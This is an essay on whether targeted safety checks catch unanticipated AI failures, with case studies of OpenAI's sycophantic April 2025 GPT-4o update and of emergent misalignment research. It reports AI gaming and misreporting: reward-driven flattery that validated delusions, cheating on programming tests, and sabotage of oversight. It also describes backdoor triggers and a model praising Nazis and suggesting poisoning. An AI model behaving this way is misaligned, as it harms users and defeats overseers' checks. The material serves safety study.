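# Can targeted safety checks catch AI failures that nobody anticipated?

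## Targeted checks, unanticipated failures and the case for complete understanding

Before releasing a model, AI developers test it for safety, mostly with targeted checks. A targeted check measures how often a danger that somebody has already identified appears, such as help with weapons, racial bias or deception of the user. Models also fail in ways that nobody had built a check for, and safety researchers disagree about how to find those failures. Some think it would require a complete account of what happens inside a model. Others expect that searching widely, setting alarms for unusual activity and learning from surprises will go far enough, or at least as far as anyone can get.

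A large language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that predicts the next fragment of a text. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input, and they form a long vector at every layer. After the main training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or by rewarding preferred answers. This changes the weights, and with them the model's manner, skills and readiness to refuse requests.

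A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as French text or a dog's ear. In the usual picture, each feature is a direction, and an activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of these directions, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, where each a measures how strongly its feature is present. Individual neurons often don't match any one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) used small artificial networks to show that a network can hold more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap only a little and few of them are active at once. This is called superposition.

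To undo it, researchers use a sparse autoencoder. They record a trained model's activations and train a second network to reconstruct each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. The training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many readable features from a one-layer model.

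### Where the list of threats comes in

Suppose a tester writes five hundred requests for help with making explosives, sends them to a model and counts the refusals. The tester uses the threat list both to pick the subject and to decide what counts as a refusal. A model that refuses all five hundred requests gets a perfect score even if it also gives dangerous medical advice.

In red-teaming, people or other models play the role of attacker. Their brief specifies the harm to provoke and what counts as success, such as the model revealing a living person's home address. The brief is therefore a list of anticipated failures. A good red-teamer may happen to find failures the brief doesn't cover, and the looser the brief, the closer the exercise comes to open-ended search.

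A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations instead of its answers. Researchers might record the activations on a thousand honest statements and on a thousand that the model produces when told to lie, then fit a rule that separates the two sets. Probes take little compute, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them. But somebody must have thought of the concept already, because the training examples have to be labelled with it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast such concept-based methods, which start from a concept that researchers propose, with reverse engineering, which starts from the network's own parts and then investigates what they do.

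Many testers now use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read another model's output and score or flag it. A judge can review far more transcripts than a person can. But its prompt can also limit the check to a list of anticipated threats. For example, a judge given a scoring guide for flattery will look for flattery and may miss other failures.

### Three senses of "unanticipated"

People call failures unanticipated for quite different reasons. Sometimes the failure is a new instance of a kind that testers already cover. For example, the test set had five hundred requests about explosives, and the model complied with one that wasn't among them. The natural remedy is to add more test items, or more varied ones.

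Sometimes researchers knew a kind of failure well, and had perhaps published on it, but nobody had put it on the checklist for that release. The gap is then in the organisation's procedures. In other cases nobody had conceived of that kind of failure, so nobody could have added it to a checklist. This is hard to establish after the fact, because a determined search of old papers and forum posts will often find someone who had described something similar, and a broad enough label ("misuse", "harm to users") will seem to have covered nearly anything.

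Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT and one of Sharkey's co-authors, examines methods for dealing with failures that developers will not meet during training and testing, and therefore get no feedback on. These failures include trojans (hidden triggers that set off bad behaviour), goals that carry over wrongly to new situations, and models that only appear to be aligned with their developers' aims. For each method, he asks whether its users must know what the failure looks like, and whether they must know how it arises inside the network.

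| | Users must know how the failure happens | Users need not know how it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Users must know what failure looks like | Ambitious mechanistic interpretability; formal verification | Targeted latent adversarial training; tests informed by the model's internals |
| Users need not know what it looks like | Interpretability plus rough edits to the model | Untargeted latent adversarial training; anomaly detection; scoping models down |

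In latent adversarial training, developers disturb a model's activations during training to provoke bad behaviour, and train the model to behave well regardless. They need to define bad behaviour for the targeted version, while in the untargeted version they try to corrupt the output as much as possible. Scoping down means removing whatever a model doesn't need for its intended job, for example by compressing it. One reader objected, with some reason, to the place of formal verification, because engineers have proved robustness properties of an image classifier without understanding how it would otherwise have failed.

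The methods that require the least knowledge of a failure mostly suppress failures without revealing them. A developer who narrows what a model can do may remove a danger without learning that it existed. At the other extreme, Casper classes ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model would produce its bad behaviour, among the methods whose users must already know what failure looks like. This classification challenges the hope that a full account of a model would reveal failures nobody had imagined.

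### The argument for complete understanding

The hope that complete understanding of a network would catch unanticipated failures has a reasonable basis. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as specifying a network's computation completely, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode, the semi-formal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. He observed that the only way to learn that one exists is to find it by trial. He suggested that if researchers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

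Joined to what targeted checks leave out, the hope becomes an argument with these premises:

1. A targeted check detects only the kind of danger for which somebody built it.
2. Nobody can list in advance every kind of misalignment that a model might have.
3. Whatever a model does, it does through its internal computation, so every kind of misalignment, foreseen or not, has a basis there.
4. A complete description of that computation includes this basis.
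5. Anyone who holds the complete description can recognise the dangerous part as dangerous.
6. Every method short of a complete description can miss something, because it samples only some behaviours or some internals.
7. Therefore only complete understanding can surface unforeseen kinds of misalignment.

The claims about targeted checks and the limits of foresight are hard to deny. The claim that misalignment has a basis in the computation is almost as hard to deny, though some harms depend as much on the people and software around a model as on the model itself. A complete description would be hard to produce, and the most concrete proposal for one is a list of features.

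Elhage and colleagues made that proposal in a section on the strategic meaning of superposition. They wanted confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, conceded that nobody knew how to show this, and suggested that the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool. Researchers have since called the idea enumerative safety. It is attractive because a list of every feature would permit claims that begin "for all features in this model", including claims that certain mechanisms do not exist, whereas ten thousand clean test runs show only that the model behaved well ten thousand times. They also recommended the list as a tool against "unknown unknowns", because it would cover the network's behaviour completely "in a sense".

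In a network without superposition, each feature would have its own neuron, so one could list the features by going through the neurons. With superposition, features interfere with one another. In a toy example, the weights through which a network reproduces its first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it, where the small ε entries are leakage from other features. This leakage also makes targeted checks less reliable. If a tester measures how closely an activation resembles known examples of deceptive behaviour, unrelated features can produce a misleading resemblance.

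The paper considers training models without superposition, which seems feasible but would greatly reduce performance, and recovering the features of an ordinary model after training, as sparse autoencoders do. It is hard to tell whether recovery is complete, because nobody knows how many features there are to find. A theorem in the paper's appendix shows that, under certain technical conditions, a toy network that can reconstruct n features, of which at most k are active at once, needs a layer whose width grows at least in proportion to k log(n/k). This bound allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the width. A dictionary of recovered features is also limited to what appeared in its training data, while the paper argues that safety claims need an account that holds outside the familiar range of inputs.

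Chris Olah of Anthropic discussed the idea in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He wrote that machine learning normally makes claims about averages over a known range of inputs, while "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case on inputs that nobody has seen. A complete set of features might help establish such a claim by offering "a hook to enumerate over". He called this idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he described superposition as the question that would determine the field's value for safety.

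The essay also gives a good argument for starting without a hypothesis. Suppose researchers look for a dog-head detector in an image classifier. A probe will seem to find one in a layer that so far represents only snouts, fur and eyes, because these together predict a dog's head very well. Somebody who searches a network for a particular thing is likely to find evidence of it whether or not it is there. This favours enumeration even for dangers that everyone has already named.

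### Who reads the list?

Even if all this succeeds and a developer has an accurate list of ten million features, the argument still depends on its fifth and weakest premise, that somebody can recognise danger in what the list contains.

A footnote in *Toy Models of Superposition* partly concedes this point. A model that represents the world must represent its unpleasant parts too, and it needs some notion of deceit to summarise *Othello*, so using a list of features to show that a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature is the wrong goal. The footnote suggests aiming for subtler claims, such as that no deceptive-behaviour feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z, where a circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them. But someone must still name deceptive behaviour and choose X, Y and Z, so interpreting the features requires the list of threats that enumerating them was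 supposed to make unnecessary.

A dangerous feature also need not look sinister. One commenter on Nanda's 2025 essay about deceptive AI pointed out that an AI might confine people for what it took to be their own good, and a search for murderous thoughts would then find nothing. Harm may also come from a combination of features, and ten million features form about fifty trillion pairs. In reply to another commenter, Nanda worried about what might emerge from many parts that each make sense on their own.

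At one feature a minute, a single reader would also need about eighty working years to get through ten million features. Olah answers that features seem to have an organisation of their own. Many fall into families, like the curve detectors in image models that differ only in orientation, and a reader who understands the family need not study each member. He also discusses having other AI systems do the reading, but is evidently reluctant because it is unclear why one should trust them. Even a trustworthy AI reader needs some idea of what to report, and if its instructions list the dangers to report, its reading is still a targeted check, though a very thorough one.

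The objection can be pushed too far, though, because people recognise many things they could never have thought up. No safety team would write down in advance "check whether the model keeps track of which days its monitors are off duty", yet anyone who found a feature for that would know to ask questions. A list helps by showing readers such things so they don't have to imagine them. It helps less when a feature looks ordinary and only its consequences are bad.

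With this concession, the argument no longer shows that only complete understanding can catch unanticipated failures. If catching them depends on a competent reader coming across something unexpected and seeing that it matters, a transcript, a comparison of two models or a strange log entry can prompt this as well as a feature list can. A complete list is still better for ruling out further dangers, because no sample can establish that none remain. Even with a complete list, the developer could claim only that the readers had recognised no other dangers.

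### Critics, and the field in late 2026

Other critics doubt that the list is attainable. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that AI models are complex systems, like weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking molecules. A person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind, but a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and so large a model would not have been needed if a paragraph were enough. Such an explanation will leave out the edge cases, where risks often arise. This objection applies less directly to enumeration, because a list of ten million features is not meant to be short. It still applies to the reader, who has to condense the list to judge it.

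Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite evidence. Researchers at DeepMind spent months on one group of components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that its performance fell when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind researchers announced that they were deprioritizing sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. That comparison tested for a known danger, where one would expect a purpose-built detector to do better. It doesn't show how well sparse autoencoders find things that nobody was looking for. The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, representation engineering, finds and adjusts patterns spread over many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty. Developers can do a lot with this method, but they have to choose the characteristic first, so it shares a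 probe's blind spot for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

Nanda's criticism carries particular weight because, as he says in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor testing from outside will provide them for AI far more capable than people, at least on current lines of research. Interpretability tools make errors, and there is no ground truth to measure progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-purpose rules alongside their clean structure. Above all, it is hard to prove that something is absent. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough, or even 99.99%.

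One commenter suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with whatever it hides. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation to date accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it addressed. Nanda added that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can contain much that nobody has understood, for example in the exact strengths of the features. All of this concerns deception, which researchers already know to look for. Ruling out a failure that nobody had anticipated would be harder still, because researchers would not know what to look for.

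Nanda hedges his forecast, mainly because large numbers of automated researchers might one day inspect every feature in detail. For now, he recommends a range of imperfect defences. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how his team moved away from full reverse engineering towards methods they can validate on today's models.

The wider field has not settled the matter. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the ambitious and pragmatic programmes as two of six current orientations. They say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also list a known defect of sparse autoencoders, which is that the features they find vary with the random seed used to start training. Two researchers could therefore get different lists of features from the same model,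 which makes it hard to call either list complete.

If nobody can have the complete list, three replies to the argument remain. The first is broad search, which means examining much of a model's behaviour or internals without defining failure in advance, and relying on a person or an LLM judge to notice problems. The second is to use anomaly signals, which are scores for how far some behaviour or internal activity departs from a trusted reference set. These can flag a case before anyone can say what is wrong with it. The third is iterative discovery, in which developers accept that they will miss some failures at first and find them late or by luck, and turn each one into a targeted check so that they don't miss the same kind again.

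## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI missed a failure, learned from its users how bad it was and then built a test for it. On Thursday 24 April the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. Users immediately complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

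Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy: seeking a person's approval at the expense of accuracy or the person's interests. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

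The rollback didn't remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times. They report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, but that OpenAI wanted to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. So a milder form of the fault had been in the product for about a month before the April update made it obvious.

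### How the training tipped towards flattery

OpenAI finishes an update with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, so giving one signal more weight reduces the others' influence.

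The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

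Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan, and the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the candid answer still leads, by 0.68 to 0.62. A second change that lowers the candid answer's score by 0.1 would also leave it ahead if made alone, but the two changes together put the flattering answer ahead, so testing each one separately would miss the problem.

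### Why every layer of review passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The company later concluded that these tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked it.

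The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone who wants help with a crime. They also included high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health, but largely did not cover well-meaning users with bad ideas. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, though more to track progress than to block a release. It reserved red-teaming and tests of severe dangers, such as bioweapons, for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

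In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH, the internal name for the version that became the April update, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, which were also one of the A/B test's measures of success. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both, so the test offered little independent evidence that the training had worked as intended.

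Later research supports this explanation. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, with 2,405 participants. A single sycophantic exchange made people less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet users consistently preferred the sycophantic models. An A/B test that measures what users like will therefore tend to favour sycophancy. After the update's release, the problem came to light mostly through what people wrote about it. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it "has potential". A reader can immediately recognise that answer as a failure, which an average of thumbs ratings cannot show.

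### The testers who felt that something was off

The remaining layer was a round of spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Experienced staff who know the company's behaviour guidelines talk to each new model at length and judge how it comes across. Some reported that this model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers from evaluations and users were favourable, a decision it has since called wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on the post-mortem, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

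Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees recalled that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the failure as sycophancy during review, and the company gave the finding too little weight.

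Suppose the only warning had been testers' sense that the model felt "slightly off". A company that stopped every release at the first sign of unease might release very little. Whether OpenAI should have stopped this one depends on how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI has published no such figure. The table assumes ten testers who judge independently, each with a 5% chance of disliking a good update and a 30% chance of noticing a bad one.

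| Testers who must object before OpenAI holds the release | Chance of holding a good update | Chance of holding a bad update |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 40% | 97% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 9% | 85% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 1% | 62% |

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which leaves perhaps three good ones. On these assumptions, letting any single tester stop a release would have delayed about one of the three. Requiring two objections would still have caught most bad updates, with a little under a one-in-four chance of delaying any of the good ones. But real testers talk to one another, so a second objection may only repeat the first, and the true figures could be much worse.

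A hold could also be temporary, lasting a few days while the uneasy testers write down what bothers them and somebody tries to reproduce it. If the complaint was excessive validation, OpenAI could have checked it easily by giving the old and new versions a hundred prompts containing bad plans. (Some researchers think that comparing the two versions' internals might also have flagged the update.) Since the March version was already sycophantic, the prompt test would have shown only how much worse the new one was, but that was what OpenAI needed to know before the launch. A short delay does little harm compared with releasing a harmful update to the 500 million people who, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, used ChatGPT each week.

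### A known failure without a check

This case was "unanticipated" in the second of the three senses, because the kind of failure was familiar but was not on the checklist. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and were still working on tests for sycophancy. The company also had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but these were not yet part of the deployment process.

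It is harder to say whether the harm to people in fragile mental states was unanticipated. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, described this as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". OpenAI's investigators were then searching its traffic for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress, so their monitoring depended on a list of threats just as the tests before launch had. Yet in 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of the harm to users, she told the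 Times, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". People who had foreseen dependence and self-harm may still not have expected a chatbot to encourage delusions of grandeur, but whether that is a new kind of failure depends on how broadly the foreseen harms are defined.

None of this required a complete account of GPT-4o's internals. But adding sycophancy to the checklist might not have been enough. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should have had tests for sycophancy, but asked what they would have shown. Earlier research had measured sycophancy mainly as agreement with false factual claims, which a tester can check against the truth. Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, the blanket validation of a person's actions and self-image, which can't be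 checked that way. A model could refuse to agree that Nice is the capital of France and still congratulate a user on a ruinous plan. If OpenAI had run only the older kind of test, it might still have approved the April update.

### From a missed failure to a standing test

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good, but did not specify how strong those signals must be. It planned to improve its offline and A/B tests and to let volunteers try some versions early. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had taken its corrective measures.

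The first published results came in August in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less often among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and the card leaves open how independent the test was of that score. If both missed the same kind of sycophancy, the model could have learned it in training without the test detecting it. Thumbs ratings had similarly served as both reward and test in April.

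Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, raised a related worry in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He granted that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term, but argued that training against specific flattering behaviour teaches a model to flatter people without their noticing, which is more dangerous in the longer term. The published scores can't show whether he is right, because flattery the scorer misses lowers them just as honesty does.

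OpenAI also extended its checks to related problems. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts and introduced tests for emotional reliance. By 2026 these tests were simulated conversations in which an artificial user pushes the model over many turns. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), 96.3% of the model's messages in the emotional-reliance test complied with policy, compared with 99.5% for its predecessor, but the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI also looked for undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance during its online experiments, and found no increase. That addresses one weakness of the April A/B test, which had measured little besides whether people liked the model. Neither this card nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a section on sycophancy,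 although OpenAI may track it under another heading.

Having a test also does not mean that a developer has solved the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Techzine (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were regularly sycophantic too, sometimes to the point of confirming delusions, three years after Anthropic built its evaluation. Anthropic cautioned that its findings about OpenAI's models might not apply to ChatGPT, because the product can add instructions and safety filters that the tests did not include. On average, the eleven models in the *Science* study, including GPT-5, Claude and Google's Gemini, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

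In 2026 OpenAI added a broader check, in which it has the new model write a new final reply to past conversations and then examines the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) says the method is meant to find novel forms of misalignment and estimate how common known ones will be. Replaying ordinary chats would very probably have produced the April flattery, since ordinary users met it within two days, but a reader or an LLM judge would still have had to regard it as a fault. OpenAI found no new classes of misaligned behaviour when it searched the simulated conversations of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. The method can also badly misjudge how common a behaviour will be, even one OpenAI already tracks. The paper's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a fault called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as frequent after release as the simulation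 had predicted.

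## Broad misalignment from training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave answers that praised Nazis, suggested poisoning a user's husband and said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It is a strong candidate for a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated.

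The training set held 6,000 short exchanges in which a user who seems to be a beginner asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a vulnerability, without warning the user. For example, when asked to copy a file, the assistant might add a line that gives everyone on the computer full access to the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the version of the study that later appeared in *Nature*.

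The researchers then asked open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored or which historical figures to invite to dinner. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that 20% of the answers were clearly misaligned on a selection of questions, and 5.9% on a larger group. The selected questions were those that brought out the behaviour most, so the lower figure is a better guide to what a tester would see without knowing where to look. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers in thousands of samples. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports that the *Nature* version keeps the 20% figure and adds a rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

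Weaker models mostly showed less of the effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo had lower rates of misalignment, and GPT-4o mini behaved normally unless asked for code. Evans suspects that training on insecure code can cause broad misalignment only if the model understands why giving that code to a beginner is a nasty thing to do.

To find out what in the data mattered, the team trained further models on altered sets.

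| Fine-tuning data | Answers to open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, undisclosed | 20% misaligned on the selected questions |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | At most 1 or 2% misaligned |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Mostly normal |
| Compliance with harmful requests (a "jailbroken" model) | Very rarely misaligned |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Misaligned with the trigger, normal without it |
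| Number sequences featuring 666, 911 and the like | Misaligned only when the question resembled the training data in form |

The secure-code model shows that training on code did not by itself cause the misalignment. The security-class version suggests that deceiving the user did, since its code is just as insecure.

### How they came upon it

Evans, who runs the Berkeley nonprofit Truthful AI, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team found the effect "in a way by accident". They were studying whether models can describe what training has done to them. A model they had trained to prefer gambles to safe payments described itself as bold, although its training data never mentioned risk. For another example, they trained a model on insecure code from an older Anthropic study. It rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100, which was reasonable, and its own alignment at 40.

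Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley. She suggested an ordinary targeted check, asking the model for a napalm recipe, and the model passed by refusing. It gave startling answers only when the researchers moved on to harmless questions. Their later comparisons explain the refusal, because the insecure-code model complied with dangerous requests somewhat more often than the original GPT-4o but far less often than a jailbroken one. A large refusal test might have shown that the model had changed, but it would have revealed little about how.

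Evans was sceptical at first, because heavy training on one narrow task can leave a model incoherent elsewhere, and some random answers will look malicious. But the model's score on a broad knowledge test had dropped only slightly, and the secure-code model stayed normal after nearly identical training.

The effect was easy to find once somebody thought to ask the model open-ended questions. If 6% of answers are misaligned and the answers are independent, ten such questions will produce at least one misaligned answer 46% of the time, and fifty will do so 95% of the time. Evans thinks even the original GPT-4 might have shown the effect. If so, anyone able to fine-tune that model could have found it long before his team did in November 2024.

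### Had nobody listed it?

Before publishing, the team described the experiment to AI researchers, including safety researchers, and asked what they expected. The researchers did not predict the result. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans adds that he knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted it either. The survey was small, but it is better evidence than most claims of surprise because the researchers answered before they knew the result.

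Earlier work had come close to this finding. Researchers knew that a little fine-tuning, sometimes even on innocent-looking data, could make a model stop refusing harmful requests. But unlike these jailbroken models, which help users who want to do harm, the insecure-code model volunteers harm to users who ask innocent questions. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had also misbehaved in ways that its developers presumably never intended, but Microsoft didn't publish an explanation that others could test. Safety researchers had also long worried about goals that carry over wrongly to new situations. That concern is broad enough to cover emergent misalignment, but too general to suggest testing a coding model by asking whom it would invite to dinner.

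Testers already checked models for praise of Hitler and dangerous medical advice, but nobody had listed the possibility that training a model to write insecure code could make it broadly malicious. Whether this counts as a new kind of failure depends on whether one sorts failures by cause or by symptom. The cause matters to testers because it determines which models seem worth testing. A developer who knew only that a model wrote insecure code would have had little reason to ask it about its wishes.

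This makes the case weaker evidence against targeted checks than it first appears. A developer who ran a general set of questions on every fine-tuned model, whatever its purpose, would probably have caught the effect without foreseeing it. But the questions work only if the model misbehaves openly. They would miss the kind of model Evans worries about, which learns to be malicious only where it can get away with it. The model with the trigger already comes close to this, because it answers normally until the trigger appears.

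### What followed the first discovery

The team published its code and data, and other groups soon followed up. By June 2025, researchers at Imperial College London had produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and material about extreme sports. Their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent than the original team's models. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported the effect in reasoning models and in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences.

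In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from car maintenance to law, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. The researchers also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, without giving the model any bad advice to copy. Because a reward score carries so little information, they suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

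To look for it, they compared GPT-4o's internals before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions. They then steered the model with each feature, adding a multiple of its direction d to the activations, x′ = x + αd, to see which changed its behaviour. Of the ten features with the strongest effect, the strongest responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the direction of this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

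Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious or mocking one because this makes bad advice more likely. The model then picks up that character's other habits. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web stories about villains and domination. The explanation is persuasive but incomplete, because different kinds of bad data produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature.

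The toxic persona feature also gave some warning that the questions did not. When Wang and colleagues mixed good data with bad, misalignment appeared in their tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, when the model still scored zero on the tests. It is unclear whether the model at 5% was already misaligned or only closer to becoming so. A model they trained to cheat on programming tasks is stronger evidence that the feature can reveal misalignment that a test misses. The feature was more active in this model, which also scored zero on the standard test for emergent misalignment, invented only months earlier. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

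None of this shows that the method can find an unknown failure, because the researchers chose and tested their features using misbehaviour they could already measure and questions known to provoke it. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones still came in the top hundred. Someone reading those hundred descriptions might well have flagged "toxic persona". But the researchers knew what they hoped to find, and they say they don't know how well they could then work out which features cause harm without a known behaviour to measure.

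### The price of learning from accidents

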